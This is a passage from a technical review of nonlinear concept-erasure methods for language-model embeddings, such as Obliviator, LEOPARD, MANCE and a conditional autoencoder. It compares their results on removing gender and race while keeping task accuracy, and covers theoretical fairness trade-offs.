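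On BERT embeddings of the DIAL tweets, KRaM lowered a neural network's accuracy at predicting race from 87.7 to 54.0 percent, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.5 to 72.4 percent. FaRM did slightly better overall, with accuracies of 54.2 percent on race and 74.8 percent on sentiment. With the kernelized version of R-LACE, accuracy on race was still 80.1 percent.

KRaM's main advantage over FaRM is that K can contain graded similarities, so the concept can be a number or a vector. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues erased scores for six religious categories from embeddings of online comments, and accuracy in detecting toxic comments fell only from 93.2 to 92.1 percent. KRaM erased a numerical concept less completely. In data on crime in American communities, the squared error in predicting the African-American share of the population rose from 0.030 to 0.104, compared with 0.251 for random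 vectors. The error in predicting the crime rate also rose, from 0.046 to 0.069.

### Matching whole distributions with a projection

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) object that a neural network eraser may damage information unrelated to the concept. Their method, LEOPARD, instead uses an orthogonal projection and compares the groups' distributions directly with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

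MMD is the distance between the groups' average feature vectors. A kernel gives its square without listing the features:

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)],

where z and z′ are independent draws from one group, and w and w′ from the other. The first two terms measure similarity within the groups and the last measures similarity between them.

In the example with group 0 at −1 or +1 and group 1 at 0, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an average similarity of 0.57 within group 0, 1 within group 1 and 0.61 between the groups, so MMD² is about 0.35. With the linear kernel xy, all three averages are zero, so MMD² is also zero even though the groups differ. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, which means that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

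kSAL also aims at equal average features, but it computes the features first and then edits them. LEOPARD edits the embedding first and computes the features of the result. If the average features are then equal under a characteristic kernel, the erased embeddings themselves have the same distribution in both groups, and no further function can separate them.

The projection is P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns of length 1 at right angles to each other, so r is the number of dimensions kept. Gradient descent minimizes

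MMD² + γ‖UᵀU − I‖²,

where the second term keeps the columns close to that form. A final step replaces the result with the nearest exact projection. Saillenfest and Lemberger add up five Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths, so that both coarse and fine differences count. For concepts with more than two values, they sum MMD² over all pairs of groups.

In the cascaded version, a projection based on LEACE removes the linear signal before the MMD training starts. The cascaded version kept more dimensions than the standard version at the same level of erasure. The table compares it with Saillenfest and Lemberger's own implementations of FaRM and KRaM, all fitted without task labels. Always guessing the same class would be right 53.5 percent of the time for gender and 50 percent for race.

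| Eraser | Gender (biographies) | Profession (biographies) | Race (tweets) | Sentiment (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | – | – |
| LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | – | – | 57.2% | 70.2% |

On the biographies, LEOPARD with 150 dimensions kept far more information about profession than KRaM at similar leakage. But FaRM and KRaM hid gender better by Saillenfest and Lemberger's estimate of how much effort a probe needs to extract it. On the tweets, LEOPARD was worse on both race and sentiment.

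The weakness comes from using a projection, which can only delete directions. Suppose the women have x = −2 or 2 and the men have x = −1 or 1. The only projection that hides gender deletes x entirely. A nonlinear eraser could keep just the sign of x, which hides gender but preserves 1 bit of information about x.

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) also deletes directions, but uses task labels to choose them. It splits embeddings into 20 components, estimates how much each component matters to a gender classifier and to a profession classifier, and removes those that matter most for gender relative to profession. Any gender information in the other components remains.

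### Obliviator's two steps

Obliviator combines a neural network eraser with a test of full independence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC takes the covariance between every feature of one variable and every feature of another, squares these covariances and adds them up. The estimate from n examples is

HSIC(Z, C) ≈ (1/n²) trace(K H L H),

where K and L are the tables of kernel values for Z and C, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. With linear kernels, HSIC is zero when the ordinary covariance is zero, which is LEACE's condition. With characteristic kernels, it is zero only when Z and C are independent.

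For a two-valued concept, HSIC is a constant multiple of MMD², so Obliviator and LEOPARD test for the concept in essentially the same way. But HSIC can also compare two vectors, and Obliviator uses it to measure how much of the original embedding remains. The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues instead relies on reconstructing X from Z and C.

Obliviator works in rounds, starting with X₁ = X. Each round has two steps:

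1. Train a small neural network that turns the current embedding Xᵢ into Z. The network minimizes HSIC(Z, C) − τ₁HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(Z, Y). The task-blind version omits the last term.
2. Find functions of Z that covary as strongly as possible with the features of X and Xᵢ, and of Y if it is available, but have zero covariance with the features of C. The values of the best functions become the next embedding, Xᵢ₊₁.

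The first step includes both X and Xᵢ because some information may be faint when measured against one but clearer against the other. HSIC adds everything into a single number, so the network tends to lose information that contributes little to the total. When task labels are available, they dominate the preservation terms. Akbari and colleagues give the labels, Y, a weight of 4, compared with 0.02 for X and 0.05 for Xᵢ.

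The second step requires no gradient training. Let M_X and Mᵢ contain the covariances between the features of Z and those of X and Xᵢ, and let the columns of Q span the combinations of features that do not covary with C. The task-blind version solves the eigenvalue problem

Qᵀ(MᵢᵀMᵢ + τ M_XᵀM_X)Q v = λv

and keeps the solutions v with the largest λ. This makes the useful information more prominent before the next round. On its own, the step would have the same weakness as kSAL, because an attacker could apply another nonlinear function to the new coordinates. The network in the next round can then reduce whatever dependence is left.

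Erasing the concept gradually seems important. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the first step's objective, leakage fell at first but levelled off above chance, even with four hidden layers. The full method took about eight minutes on one graphics processor to erase gender from the BERT biographies without task labels. It spent two thirds of that time lowering the probes' accuracy from 60 percent to chance.

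### From zero HSIC to a finite dataset

If the population HSIC with characteristic kernels is exactly zero, then Z and C are independent, and no classifier can predict C from Z better than a constant guess. This is a theorem, but training does not satisfy its condition. Akbari and colleagues estimate HSIC from a sample and approximate the Gaussian kernel with a few thousand random features, because the full kernel matrices would be too large. Two different distributions can have the same averages over those features, so the approximate HSIC can be zero even when Z and C are dependent. The optimization is also nonconvex, so training may end at a poor solution.

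Leakage can be high even when HSIC is tiny. For example, the embeddings might be single numbers spaced 0.01 apart from 0 to 10, with women and men alternating. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 barely distinguishes neighbours, so HSIC is almost zero. A classifier that alternates its predictions at the same spacing would still identify everyone's gender.

Akbari and colleagues warn that a deterministic eraser could shuffle the groups together like this, and that an attacker could reverse the shuffling. They therefore test with narrow-kernel classifiers as well as neural networks. The evidence for Obliviator is that these classifiers fail to recover the concept, and they regard a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. LEOPARD has the same gap between theorem and practice, since it minimizes an estimate of MMD on batches of a few thousand examples.

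### Obliviator with and without task labels

Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy among ten nonlinear probes: three training runs of a neural network and seven support vector machines with different settings. They repeated the measurement after each round, which shows how task accuracy falls as erasure proceeds.

On frozen BERT embeddings without task labels, Obliviator reduced leakage to about chance on the biographies and on both DIAL tasks. The best competing method left leakage 8 percentage points above chance on the biographies, 9 on the sentiment set and 12 on the mention set. Obliviator also had higher task accuracy than its competitors at every level of leakage. KRaM looks weaker here than in its original tests, probably in part because it is harder to hide a concept from these ten probes than from the single standard network used in those tests.

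Obliviator erased race from the tweets with little loss of accuracy on either task when it had task labels, but with a noticeable loss when it didn't. Labels made less difference for the BERT biographies. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the 28 professions are prominent enough in the embeddings for the terms in X and Xᵢ to preserve them, whereas a single yes-or-no attribute of a tweet is less prominent.

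How much accuracy erasure loses on the target also depends on how closely the concept and the target are related. In another task-blind experiment, Akbari and colleagues used tweet embeddings from DeepMoji, a network trained on emojis, and varied the mix of dialects. In the 80 percent sample, 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad tweets were in African-American English. The table shows the accuracy of predicting sentiment after erasure had lowered the accuracy of predicting race to each level.

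| Accuracy on race | 50% sample | 60% sample | 70% sample | 80% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Near-complete erasure lowered sentiment accuracy by less than 1 point in the balanced sample and by almost 15 points in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of HSIC, but part of it is unavoidable. In the 80 percent sample, a tweet's sentiment predicts its race label with 80 percent accuracy. If Z contains no information about race, no classifier can predict sentiment from Z with more than 70 percent accuracy in that sample, however good the original embeddings were.

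### Embeddings from more capable models

Akbari and colleagues also erased gender from biography embeddings from four language models. The results for GPT-2 were close to those for BERT, which is of similar size. Erasure reduced profession accuracy less on embeddings from a Llama model with one billion parameters and from the larger DeepSeek model. With task labels, Obliviator erased gender completely from the DeepSeek embeddings with only a mild loss of profession accuracy.

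They attribute this to more capable models storing gender and profession more separately, which lets an eraser remove one with less damage to the other. They conclude that the loss measured on BERT reflects what that model learned, and not necessarily how gender and profession are related in the world. The DeepSeek result supports this. Professions differ in their share of women, so some loss is unavoidable, but no more than the mild loss that Obliviator achieved on DeepSeek.

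It is less clear that capability is the cause. Llama's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions and DeepSeek's have 4,096, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2. The improvement may instead come from longer vectors having more room to store attributes separately. Without task labels, the improvement over BERT was about the same for DeepSeek as for the much smaller Llama model.

The benefit also depended on the eraser. FaRM did about as well on Llama's embeddings as on BERT's. KRaM erased gender more thoroughly from DeepSeek's embeddings than from Llama's, but it also reduced profession-prediction accuracy more.

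## What can guide preservation when no task is given?

Without task labels, an eraser cannot measure how well the erased embedding Z predicts the task label Y. It has to preserve some other property that may also keep what a later user needs. LEACE keeps the squared change small, LEOPARD uses only an orthogonal projection, KRaM holds the volume of the embeddings constant, and Obliviator keeps Z dependent on the original embedding X. Of two methods from 2026, the conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues keeps enough information to reconstruct X, and MANCE keeps edited embeddings close to those that a model naturally produces.

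### Comparing the stand-ins

Two simple operations show how poorly these stand-ins can track whether information is preserved. Replacing every embedding with another drawn at random from the same collection destroys all the information the vector carried about its input. Dividing every embedding by 100 loses no information, because multiplying by 100 recovers the original.

| Stand-in | Random replacement (all information lost) | Division by 100 (no information lost) |
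|---|---|---|
| Small squared change | poor score | poor score |
| Orthogonal projection | ruled out | ruled out |
| Constant volume | good score | poor score |
| High HSIC between Z and X, with a fixed kernel | poor score | poor score |
| Accurate reconstruction | poor score | good score |
| Closeness to natural embeddings | good score | poor score |

Only reconstruction scores both operations correctly, though it has failures of its own.

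A small squared change protects linear models that the user already has and does not retrain, but squared change is a crude measure of lost information. For embeddings that average zero, dividing by 100 keeps all the information but produces a squared change equal to 98 percent of their total variance. Replacing every embedding with zero removes all the information and produces a squared change of 100 percent, which is only slightly larger.

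An orthogonal projection leaves distances along the remaining directions unchanged and never moves two embeddings further apart, which is useful for search. But it can only delete directions, so it also removes any useful information that shares a direction with the concept, as in the earlier example where hiding gender meant deleting x entirely.

Keeping the total volume of the embeddings constant protects against collapse. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained an eraser to maximize the groups' volumes minus the total volume, the total volume dropped sharply. KRaM prevents this by penalizing changes in the total volume. But volume does not depend on which embedding ends up where, and neither term of KRaM's objective compares an embedding with its erased version.

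The effect shows up in GloVe word embeddings. For each word, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the nearest half of the vocabulary stayed in the nearest half after erasure. Random vectors would score 0.50, and KRaM scored 0.65. KRaM also lowered the embeddings' agreement with human ratings of word similarity from 0.70 to 0.48. R-LACE scored 0.93 on preserving neighbourhoods, but a neural network could still predict gender from its output with 95.5 percent accuracy, compared with 52.6 percent for KRaM.

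### Why dependence on X differs from information about X

Obliviator rewards a high HSIC between Z and X. HSIC adds up squared covariances between features, so it can reward an eraser for storing one strong signal twice. Let X consist of two independent coordinates, x₁ = ±3 and x₂ = ±1, with each sign equally likely. Suppose Z also has two coordinates, each with a variance of 1. With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of X and Z:

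| Erased embedding Z | HSIC(Z, X) | I(X; Z) |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁/3, x₂) | 3² + 1² = 10 | 2 bits |
| (x₁/3, x₁/3) | 3² + 3² = 18 | 1 bit |

Maximizing HSIC therefore leads to the embedding with less information.

Simai and colleagues prove that no function converts HSIC with fixed Gaussian kernels into mutual information. If two pairs of variables X and Z have different amounts of mutual information, shrinking Z in each pair lowers HSIC continuously towards zero but leaves the mutual information unchanged, because shrinking is reversible. With the right amount of shrinking, both pairs reach the same HSIC but still differ in mutual information.

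Obliviator normalizes its variables, which limits the effect of simple rescaling. But it does not require the coordinates of Z to be uncorrelated with equal variances, a constraint that would rule out the duplicate in the example. HSIC still suits the erasure term, because the goal there is to reduce dependence to zero, and with characteristic kernels HSIC is zero exactly when mutual information is.

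### The conditional autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input into a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. In the version of Simai and colleagues, the encoder e sees only X, and its output is the erased embedding, Z = e(X). The decoder d sees both Z and the concept label C. The loss is

average of ‖X − d(Z, C)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, C),

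where λ sets the weight of erasure against reconstruction.

This loss follows from the aim of making I(X; Z) as large as possible while keeping Z independent of C. The earlier derivation of the information limit showed that, under independence,

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The data determine H(X | C), so the eraser can change only H(X | Z, C), the uncertainty about the original embedding given both Z and the concept label. Keeping the most information about X therefore means minimizing this uncertainty. It is zero if the decoder rebuilds X exactly.

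The decoder needs the label because otherwise the two parts of the loss would conflict. If the decoder had to rebuild a female nurse's embedding from Z alone, Z would have to record her gender. With the label supplied separately, the encoder can output "nurse" and the decoder can combine it with "female".

Both networks have two layers, and Z has 512 numbers. The training algorithm scales each code to length 1 before computing HSIC, so the encoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking Z. It updates both networks together, without the alternating updates of adversarial methods. Five hundred passes through the BERT biographies took about nine minutes on one graphics processor, and Simai and colleagues estimate 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues reported about eight minutes for their task-blind run on these data, so the speed advantage depends on the hardware and on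 how many rounds Obliviator needs.

### What the theorems guarantee

Under the model X = f(U, C), Z reaches the information limit if it is independent of C and the decoder reconstructs X perfectly. Z then also has the same entropy as U, and anyone with both Z and C can work out U exactly.

A second result covers imperfect reconstruction. It assumes that a function h recovers U from an embedding and its concept label and magnifies distances by at most a factor L. If the average squared reconstruction error is ε, applying h to the decoder's output recovers U with an average squared error of at most L²ε.

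When U has finitely many values at least Δ apart, picking the nearest value gives the wrong one with probability at most 4L²ε/Δ². For example, if U has four equally common values at least 1 apart, with L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error rate is at most 4 percent, and Z keeps at least 1.69 of the 2 bits about U for someone who knows C. Nobody can calculate this bound for a language model's embeddings, because U is unobserved and L is unknown.

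The bound does not limit leakage, since an encoder that copies X unchanged easily satisfies it. Simai and colleagues prove complete erasure only for exact independence, and training on a finite sample with an approximate HSIC does not ensure exact independence.

Reconstruction error has the same weakness as squared change. Dropping a coordinate with little variance barely raises either one, even if that coordinate carries the only sign of a rare disease. The theorem's L is large in this case because recovering the diagnosis from an embedding greatly magnifies small errors.

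### Do the assumptions hold?

The useful content (U) is not independent of the concept (C) when the two are correlated, as profession and gender are. Simai and colleagues ran a simulation in which they gradually made the concept depend on one of three hidden numbers. The eraser still hid the concept, and it lost information mainly about that number. The simulation used λ = 50, ten times the main setting for real embeddings.

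The entropy theorems also assume discrete variables, so for real-valued embeddings they need finite precision. This matters less than the assumption about relabelling.

Simai and colleagues prove that the encoder gives each value of U the same code in every concept group, but they need to assume that no relabelling of U preserves its distribution. Without this assumption, a code can satisfy both training aims and still be hard to use, as in the XOR example.

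A continuous U always violates the assumption. Swapping its 10th percentile with its 90th, its 20th with its 80th, and so on leaves its distribution unchanged. For a Gaussian U that averages zero, this swap reverses the sign. Suppose the encoder outputs Z = U for men and Z = −U for women. Z has the same distribution in both groups, and a decoder that knows the gender can restore the sign, so erasure and reconstruction are both perfect. A user who does not know the gender can learn the size of U but, if the groups are equally common, nothing about its sign.

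Treating the training data as a discrete distribution doesn't rescue the assumption, because embeddings that each occur once are all equally probable.

The simulation suggests that training can avoid the sign-reversing solution. That solution was available because the hidden numbers were Gaussian, yet the erased embeddings preserved the numbers that were independent of the concept. A stricter check was to decode each Z with a different concept label and compare the result with the true embedding for that label. An encoder that reversed signs between groups would have failed this check. The squared error was 0.011 when U and C were independent and 0.206 when U determined C, compared with about 1.5 for leaving the embedding unchanged.

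A likely explanation is that a neural network learns to treat both groups alike more easily than it learns to detect the group and reverse the sign. But this depends on training, which the theorem doesn't cover. The simulated embeddings also contained an exact copy of U, which made the simpler solution unusually easy to find.

### Results on biographies and tweets

On the BERT biographies, the autoencoder kept about 74 percent accuracy on profession when a probe could predict gender with about 56 percent accuracy, close to the 53.7 percent baseline. The table compares the autoencoder with Obliviator at similar leakage. In each range, the lower figure is for the weaker of Obliviator's two versions.

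| Embeddings | Accuracy on gender | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserved profession better than the task-aware version of Obliviator, even though it never trained on profession labels. This comparison helps in judging the choice of stand-in because both methods use the same encoder network and penalize HSIC between Z and C. They differ mainly in how they preserve information, although Obliviator also has its second step. Erasure on Llama was incomplete, since 63 percent is about 9 points above the baseline.

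On the DIAL mention task, the autoencoder did about as well as task-aware Obliviator. On the sentiment task, it kept more accuracy than either version of Obliviator once leakage was low. Simai and colleagues also tried to predict race from the erased tweets with other kinds of probes. On the sentiment set, none beat the baseline by more than 1 point. On the mention set, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3 percent against a baseline of 50.1 percent, so some information about race remained.

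The reported results depend on task labels in one way. Simai and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and reported results from the seed with the highest task accuracy minus leakage. A data holder who doesn't know the task can't choose a seed this way and should expect somewhat worse results. The choice doesn't obviously favour the autoencoder, since they applied the same rule to every method.

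The weight λ matters too. On BERT, values between 0.1 and 0.5 kept 76 to 77 percent accuracy on profession. At λ = 5, accuracy fell to 54.7 percent on gender and 72.3 percent on profession. Larger values gave little further erasure.

Giving the decoder the concept does not guarantee good results. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues earlier tested ICVAE, a similar autoencoder, on the DIAL sentiment data. It reduced accuracy on race to 53.3 percent, but also reduced accuracy on sentiment from 75.5 to 66.5 percent. KRaM kept sentiment accuracy at 72.4 percent with nearly the same leakage. The newer autoencoder's advantage therefore depends on its design and training as well as on the principle of reconstruction.

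### Getting an embedding of the original size

Z has 512 numbers, so it does not fit a classifier or search index built for the original embeddings, which have a different length. To restore the original length, the holder can run the decoder on every Z with the same concept label, such as "man". Each decoded embedding then looks like that of a man's biography, whatever the person's gender.

Simai and colleagues retrained a profession classifier on BERT embeddings decoded this way and got 80.0 percent accuracy, compared with 80.5 percent for the original embeddings. The decoded vector is a function of Z, so decoding cannot restore information about profession that erasure removed. Probes on the thoroughly erased codes reached only about 74 percent, which suggests either that the encoder in the decoding test had erased less gender information or that the probes missed some of the information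 in the codes.

### The manifold hypothesis

A model's embeddings may have thousands of coordinates, but real inputs do not fill the whole space. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that natural embeddings lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. For embeddings of text used to study sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), they estimated that the manifold has between 34 and 53 dimensions.

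They hypothesize that if two edits hide the concept equally well, the one that stays on this surface does less damage to other information. They reason that natural embeddings vary along the surface in meaningful ways, while an edit that leaves the surface produces a vector unlike any the model would output.

Random replacement showed that being near natural embeddings is not enough, because every replacement is a natural embedding but belongs to somebody else. MANCE therefore also limits how far each embedding moves in one step.

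### How MANCE edits an embedding

MANCE trains a neural network to predict the concept and uses its gradient, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. It then repeats these steps for every embedding x, for 60 rounds:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of x among the original, unedited embeddings. Subtract their average and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions v₁, v₂, … in which they vary most, with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measuring the spread. The leading directions approximate the surface near x and form its tangent space.
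2. Scale the network's gradient to length 1 and call it g. Keep only the part along the tangent directions, and give more weight to directions with more natural variation: w = Σ σⱼ(vⱼᵀg)vⱼ. Scale w to length 1.
3. Replace x with x − s(wᵀx)w. Choose s as large as possible without moving x by more than a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours, and never above 64.

The method retrains the network every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can leave a subtler one that the old network did not use. It sets the number of tangent directions from an estimate of the surface's dimension, with a minimum of eight.

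Suppose the embedding has three coordinates and g = (0.48, 0.36, 0.80). The neighbours vary along the first coordinate with σ = 3 and along the second with σ = 1, but hardly at all along the third. MANCE drops the third coordinate, although the concept prediction is most sensitive to it. Multiplying each of the others by its σ gives (1.44, 0.36, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives w ≈ (0.97, 0.24, 0). If the average distance to the neighbours is 2, the step can be at most 0.2 long.

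If x has a component of 0.05 along w, the largest allowed s is 0.2/0.05 = 4, which changes the component from 0.05 to −0.15. The step overshoots zero rather than simply removing the component. Such overshooting must be common, since s averaged about 29 in the language experiments.

The cap on step size keeps each tangent estimate local but does not guarantee that the final embedding stays near its starting point. If the distance to the neighbours stays about the same, 60 rounds can move an embedding up to six times that distance.

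### When the surface separates the groups

Staying on the surface can prevent erasure. Suppose all women's embeddings lie on one horizontal line and all men's on another line above it. Every embedding's nearest neighbours have the same gender, so the tangent direction is horizontal. The gradient is vertical, so its projection onto the tangent is zero. With small irregularities in the data, the projection is tiny but nonzero, and step 2 scales it back up to full length. MANCE would then move the embeddings sideways, which could damage other information without hiding gender.

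Moving the groups to the same average height solves this example, and LEACE does exactly that. Avitan and colleagues call the version that applies LEACE first MANCE+. MANCE++ adds a second preparatory step, CovMatch, which compares the covariance matrices of the two groups:

ΔΣ = Σ₁ − Σ₀.

CovMatch deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most, which are the eigenvectors of ΔΣ with the largest absolute eigenvalues. This resembles the label-free quadratic eraser of Quirke and Belrose. LEACE and CovMatch together remove at most about three dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and the rounds of small edits deal with what remains.

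How much of a concept remains after LEACE and CovMatch depends on the concept. Across 13 language models, a neural network could then predict sycophancy only 0.3 points above the baseline, so the manifold step had almost nothing to remove. For gender, the gap was 14.8 points, and the full method removed nearly all of it.

### Effects on attributes outside the training data

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 settings. Thirty-nine used text embeddings from the middle layer of each of 13 language models, which had 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and covered three concepts. For each concept, the researchers chose a control attribute whose labels MANCE did not use for its edits: profession when erasing gender, answer preference when erasing sycophancy, and helpfulness when erasing whether a response was safe.

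The other 80 settings used CelebA images. The researchers erased each of the 40 attributes and checked two sets of controls: the five attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated controls included lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard.

They set limits on how much accuracy on the controls could fall, then picked the round with the least leakage within each limit. The table gives leakage in percentage points above the baseline, averaged only over the text settings where the method stayed within the limit.

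| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point limit | Settings within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 of 39 | 4.0 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 of 39 | 1.8 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 38 of 39 | 0.7 | 39 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 38 of 39 |

Under the 5-point limit, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to the baseline for 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so for none. Accuracy on profession fell by an average of 1.4 points. However, Avitan and colleagues report elsewhere that Obliviator stayed within the 1-point limit in only 13 of the 39 settings, which contradicts the table, so the comparison with Obliviator is hard to interpret.

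The helpfulness control also looks weak. Its accuracy changed by exactly 0.0 points for 10 of the 13 models, even though the researchers trained a new probe after erasure. That would happen if the old and new probes both gave every example the same answer, in which case they could not detect any damage.

On CelebA, MANCE++ stayed within the 1-point limit for 39 of 40 attributes with the least correlated controls. With the most correlated controls, it did so for only 19, and Obliviator for 2. MANCE without the preparatory steps stayed within the limit for all 40, but leakage averaged 4.3 points, compared with 0.5 for MANCE++ on its 19. Plain MANCE met the limit more often partly because it starts from the unedited embeddings and researchers can stop it before it does much damage, whereas MANCE++ starts after LEACE and CovMatch have already removed information.

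The image results are noisy. Each setting had 1,200 training images and 300 test images, so the standard error of a single accuracy can reach 2.9 points, well above the strictest limit. The leakage test was also easy to pass. LEACE alone reduced 16 of the 40 attributes to chance on it, even for a neural network. But He and colleagues found that neural networks could still recover most CelebA attributes after LEACE. They used far more images and measured ranking, which doesn't reward a probe for always choosing the more common answer.

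MANCE edits the embeddings without using task information, but the round at which to stop was chosen using accuracy on the controls, measured on the test data. The results therefore show that good stopping points exist, but not how someone with labels only for C could find them.

### Does staying on the manifold explain the results?

Avitan and colleagues tested the hypothesis by running a version of MANCE++ that follows the full gradient instead of its projection onto the tangent space. It left 5.7 points of leakage under the 1-point limit and stayed within that limit in only 20 of 39 text settings. Under the 5-point limit, it left 10.0 points in 32 settings. The researchers attribute the difference from MANCE++'s results to the manifold constraint.

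But the unconstrained version also dropped the limit on each embedding's step length and used s = 29.31, the average from MANCE++, for every embedding. An embedding with a component of 1 along the gradient then moves 29.31 units, however close its neighbours are. The poor results could therefore come from oversized steps rather than from leaving the surface. A fairer test would take steps along the full gradient with the same lengths as those of MANCE++.

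The evidence for MANCE as an addition to other erasers is better. Under the 1-point limit, applying it after LEACE reduced average leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points, and applying it after INLP reduced leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points. So its nonlinear edits remove information that linear erasers leave, whether or not the manifold is the reason.

MANCE returns vectors of the original length, so they can go into an existing index or back into the language model. However, the holder must keep the original embeddings, because editing a new one requires finding its neighbours among them. MANCE took about eight minutes for a set of 12,000 biographies, while LEACE took under four seconds.

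### The autoencoder and MANCE have not met in a direct test

No published experiment appears to compare MANCE with the conditional autoencoder. Avitan and colleagues released MANCE in July 2026. Simai and colleagues released the autoencoder in October and did not include MANCE among their baselines. A November paper by He and colleagues cites the autoencoder but tests only linear erasers.

Both teams erased gender from biographies using the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to the baseline and lowered accuracy on profession by 3.4 points. The autoencoder left gender prediction at 63 percent and lowered profession accuracy by about 2 points. These results do not show that MANCE++ erases better, because the teams used different embeddings and leakage tests. Avitan and colleagues fitted MANCE++ on 7,200 middle-layer embeddings and tested leakage with a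 small network trained for 200 steps. Simai and colleagues averaged the model's token embeddings over each biography and tested leakage with a network that had five hidden layers and was trained for up to 200 passes through the data. This larger network could detect leakage that the smaller one would miss.

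## What is lost when the eraser does not know the task?

If the target variable Y is associated with the concept C, some of the information that predicts Y also predicts C. Any eraser that hides C completely must destroy part of that information. Labels for Y do not remove this limit. They help mainly by allowing the eraser to aim instead at hiding only what the embedding reveals about C beyond what Y already reveals.

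### Unequal base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier's predictions are independent of C, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the base rates:

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |P(Y = 1 | C = 0) − P(Y = 1 | C = 1)|.

A classifier that predicts "yes" for a share p of a group with base rate b must be wrong about at least |p − b| of that group. If the erased embedding Z is independent of C, so is every prediction from Z, and p is the same in both groups. The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least |p − b₀| + |p − b₁|, which is never smaller than |b₀ − b₁|. This bound holds for any classifier that a later user trains on Z.

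In the earlier example, 90 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men were nurses, so the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.4. If the groups are equally large, no classifier can be right more than 80 percent of the time, which is exactly the accuracy that the eraser with three outputs allowed. If one group is small, overall accuracy can be high even when many predictions for that group are wrong. With a minority of 5 percent, a classifier could be perfect for the majority and wrong about 40 percent of the minority, yet have an overall error of only 2 percent.

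Incomplete erasure lowers the bound by the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. If the groups are equally large and the best possible probe predicts C with 55 percent accuracy, that distance is 0.1, and the minimum in the example drops from 0.4 to 0.3.

The bound sets a minimum for the total error, not for the error that erasure adds. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on American census records to predict whether people earned at least $50,000. In the data, 31.0 percent of the men and 11.3 percent of the women did. Without any protection of gender, the error rates for men and women already added up to 0.275, above the minimum of 0.197. Strong adversarial training raised the sum to 0.360, but the bound does not show that this increase was necessary.

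When the base rates are equal, the minimum is zero. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can satisfy seven common definitions of group fairness for an unknown task exactly only when the base rates are equal, and approximately otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) points out that at the other extreme, where C determines Y, a Z without information about C has none about Y either.

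### Guarantees for every future task

Two theorems in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) imply that a data holder cannot certify an erased embedding once for all later uses.

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive answers equally often in both groups. No representation that allows a non-constant classifier can guarantee this for every population. Suppose a representation Z records only whether a person is a nurse or a surgeon, and half of the men and half of the women are nurses. Z then carries no information about gender. But if a later user collects data in which all the men are surgeons and all the women are nurses, the same Z reveals everyone's gender.

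The guarantee of independence fails when the mix of people within a group changes, for instance because a job advertisement attracts experienced women and inexperienced men. Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. That difference in group sizes is harmless by itself, because independence means P(Z | C = 0) = P(Z | C = 1), and neither side depends on how large the groups are.

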